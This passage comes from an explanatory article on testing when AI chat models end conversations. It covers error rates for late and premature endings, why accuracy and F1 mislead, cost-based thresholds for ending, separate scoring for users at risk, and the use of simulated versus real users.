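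| User at risk | The user's farewell suggests suicide | The model writes a plain goodbye or closes the chat | Not scored |

In an ordinary chat, an ending is a reply that leaves the user nothing to answer. If the model has an end-conversation tool, the tester should count its use separately, because it locks the thread, whereas the user can still write back after a reply without a question.

Hopeless cases need the most care, because a tester who includes only impossible requests will reward a model for giving up quickly. Each impossible request should be paired with one that looks equally bad at first but has a solution. In the solvable version of the parcel case, for example, the user might have a tracking number that the courier's website accepts.

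The score for users at risk should be kept separate, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for failures. It should also be based on many conversations. A model that makes no mistakes in 300 of them could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, by the same calculation that gave the upper limits on engagement bait.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a test has 100 conversations of five turns each, and the right moment to end is always the fifth turn. At every turn, the model either continues or ends the conversation. A model that always continues is right on 400 of the 500 turns, so its accuracy is 80% even though it misses every ending.

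Two error rates show the problem immediately:

late ending rate = endings missed / turns where the model should end

premature ending rate = wrong endings / turns where the model should continue

The table compares the model that never ends a conversation with three other imaginary models. The last column assumes that the wrong endings occur at random across the first four turns and that each one would close the conversation.

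| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Late ending rate | Premature ending rate | Conversations cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends | 80% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Careless | 80% | 55 | 40% | 15% | 48% |
| Cautious | 92% | 75 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Eager | 87% | 75 | 0% | 17% | 52% |

The careless model finds 60 of the 100 endings but also ends wrongly on 60 other turns, so it has the same accuracy as the model that never ends. F1 gives those two different scores, but gives the same score to the cautious model, which never cuts anyone off, and the eager one, which cuts off about half of all users.

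The last column matters because small errors add up over a conversation. If a model ends the conversation prematurely on 15% of turns, the chance of getting through four turns is 0.85⁴, or 52%. Even a 5% rate would cut short 19% of four-turn conversations, and a larger share of longer ones.

Averaging how early or late each ending comes would also hide mistakes. In Mastroianni's survey, people's preferred endings differed from the actual ones by seven minutes on average. He points out that if the answers are simply added up, people who wanted more time cancel out those who wanted less, and everyone appears satisfied. A tester should report early and late endings separately, along with the number of unnecessary turns in each late one, since a late ending can involve anything from one extra "Anything else?" to forty minutes of failed repairs.

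### How sure a model should be

The two error rates usually pull against each other, so a developer has to choose a balance. Let p be the probability that the user's purpose is already met, E the cost of ending too early and L the cost of continuing too long. Ending is better when

(1 − p) × E < p × L, or equivalently p > E / (E + L)

If ending too early and ending too late are equally bad, the model should end the conversation once it estimates a probability above 50% that it is time to end. If ending too early is nine times as bad, it should wait until that probability reaches 90%.

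The harm from stopping by mistake differs between the three decisions. Leaving out a closing offer does little harm, because a user who wants more can ask, so a model can do it on fairly weak evidence. Leaving out part of an answer does more harm, since the user may not know that anything is missing. Locking the chat stops the user from asking at all. A model that used one threshold for all three would lock chats too readily or make too many closing offers.

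### Simulated and real users

A tester can run the model on fixed transcripts or let it talk to a simulated user. Fixed transcripts take little compute and give every model the same cases, but they show only whether the model recognises an ending. With a simulated user, the tester can also see whether a needless question prolongs the conversation.

The simulated user has to be able to leave the conversation, which rules out most assistants that are simply prompted to play the user. It should also be as vague and impatient as real people, because a cooperative one would make unfinished conversations look rarer than they are. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the user model from Naous and colleagues did.

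Simulated users also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues check each conversation before scoring the agent, and rerun it if the caller has strayed from the script. In tests of four systems, this happened in 12.0% of runs. Without such a check, a caller who hangs up for no reason would look like a premature ending by the model.

Some of the testing has to involve real people with problems of their own and no minimum number of turns. Afterwards, the tester can ask whether they got what they came for and, as Mastroianni's team did, whether there was a point when they were ready to stop. A follow-up a few days later would identify people who left satisfied but then found that their problem wasn't solved.
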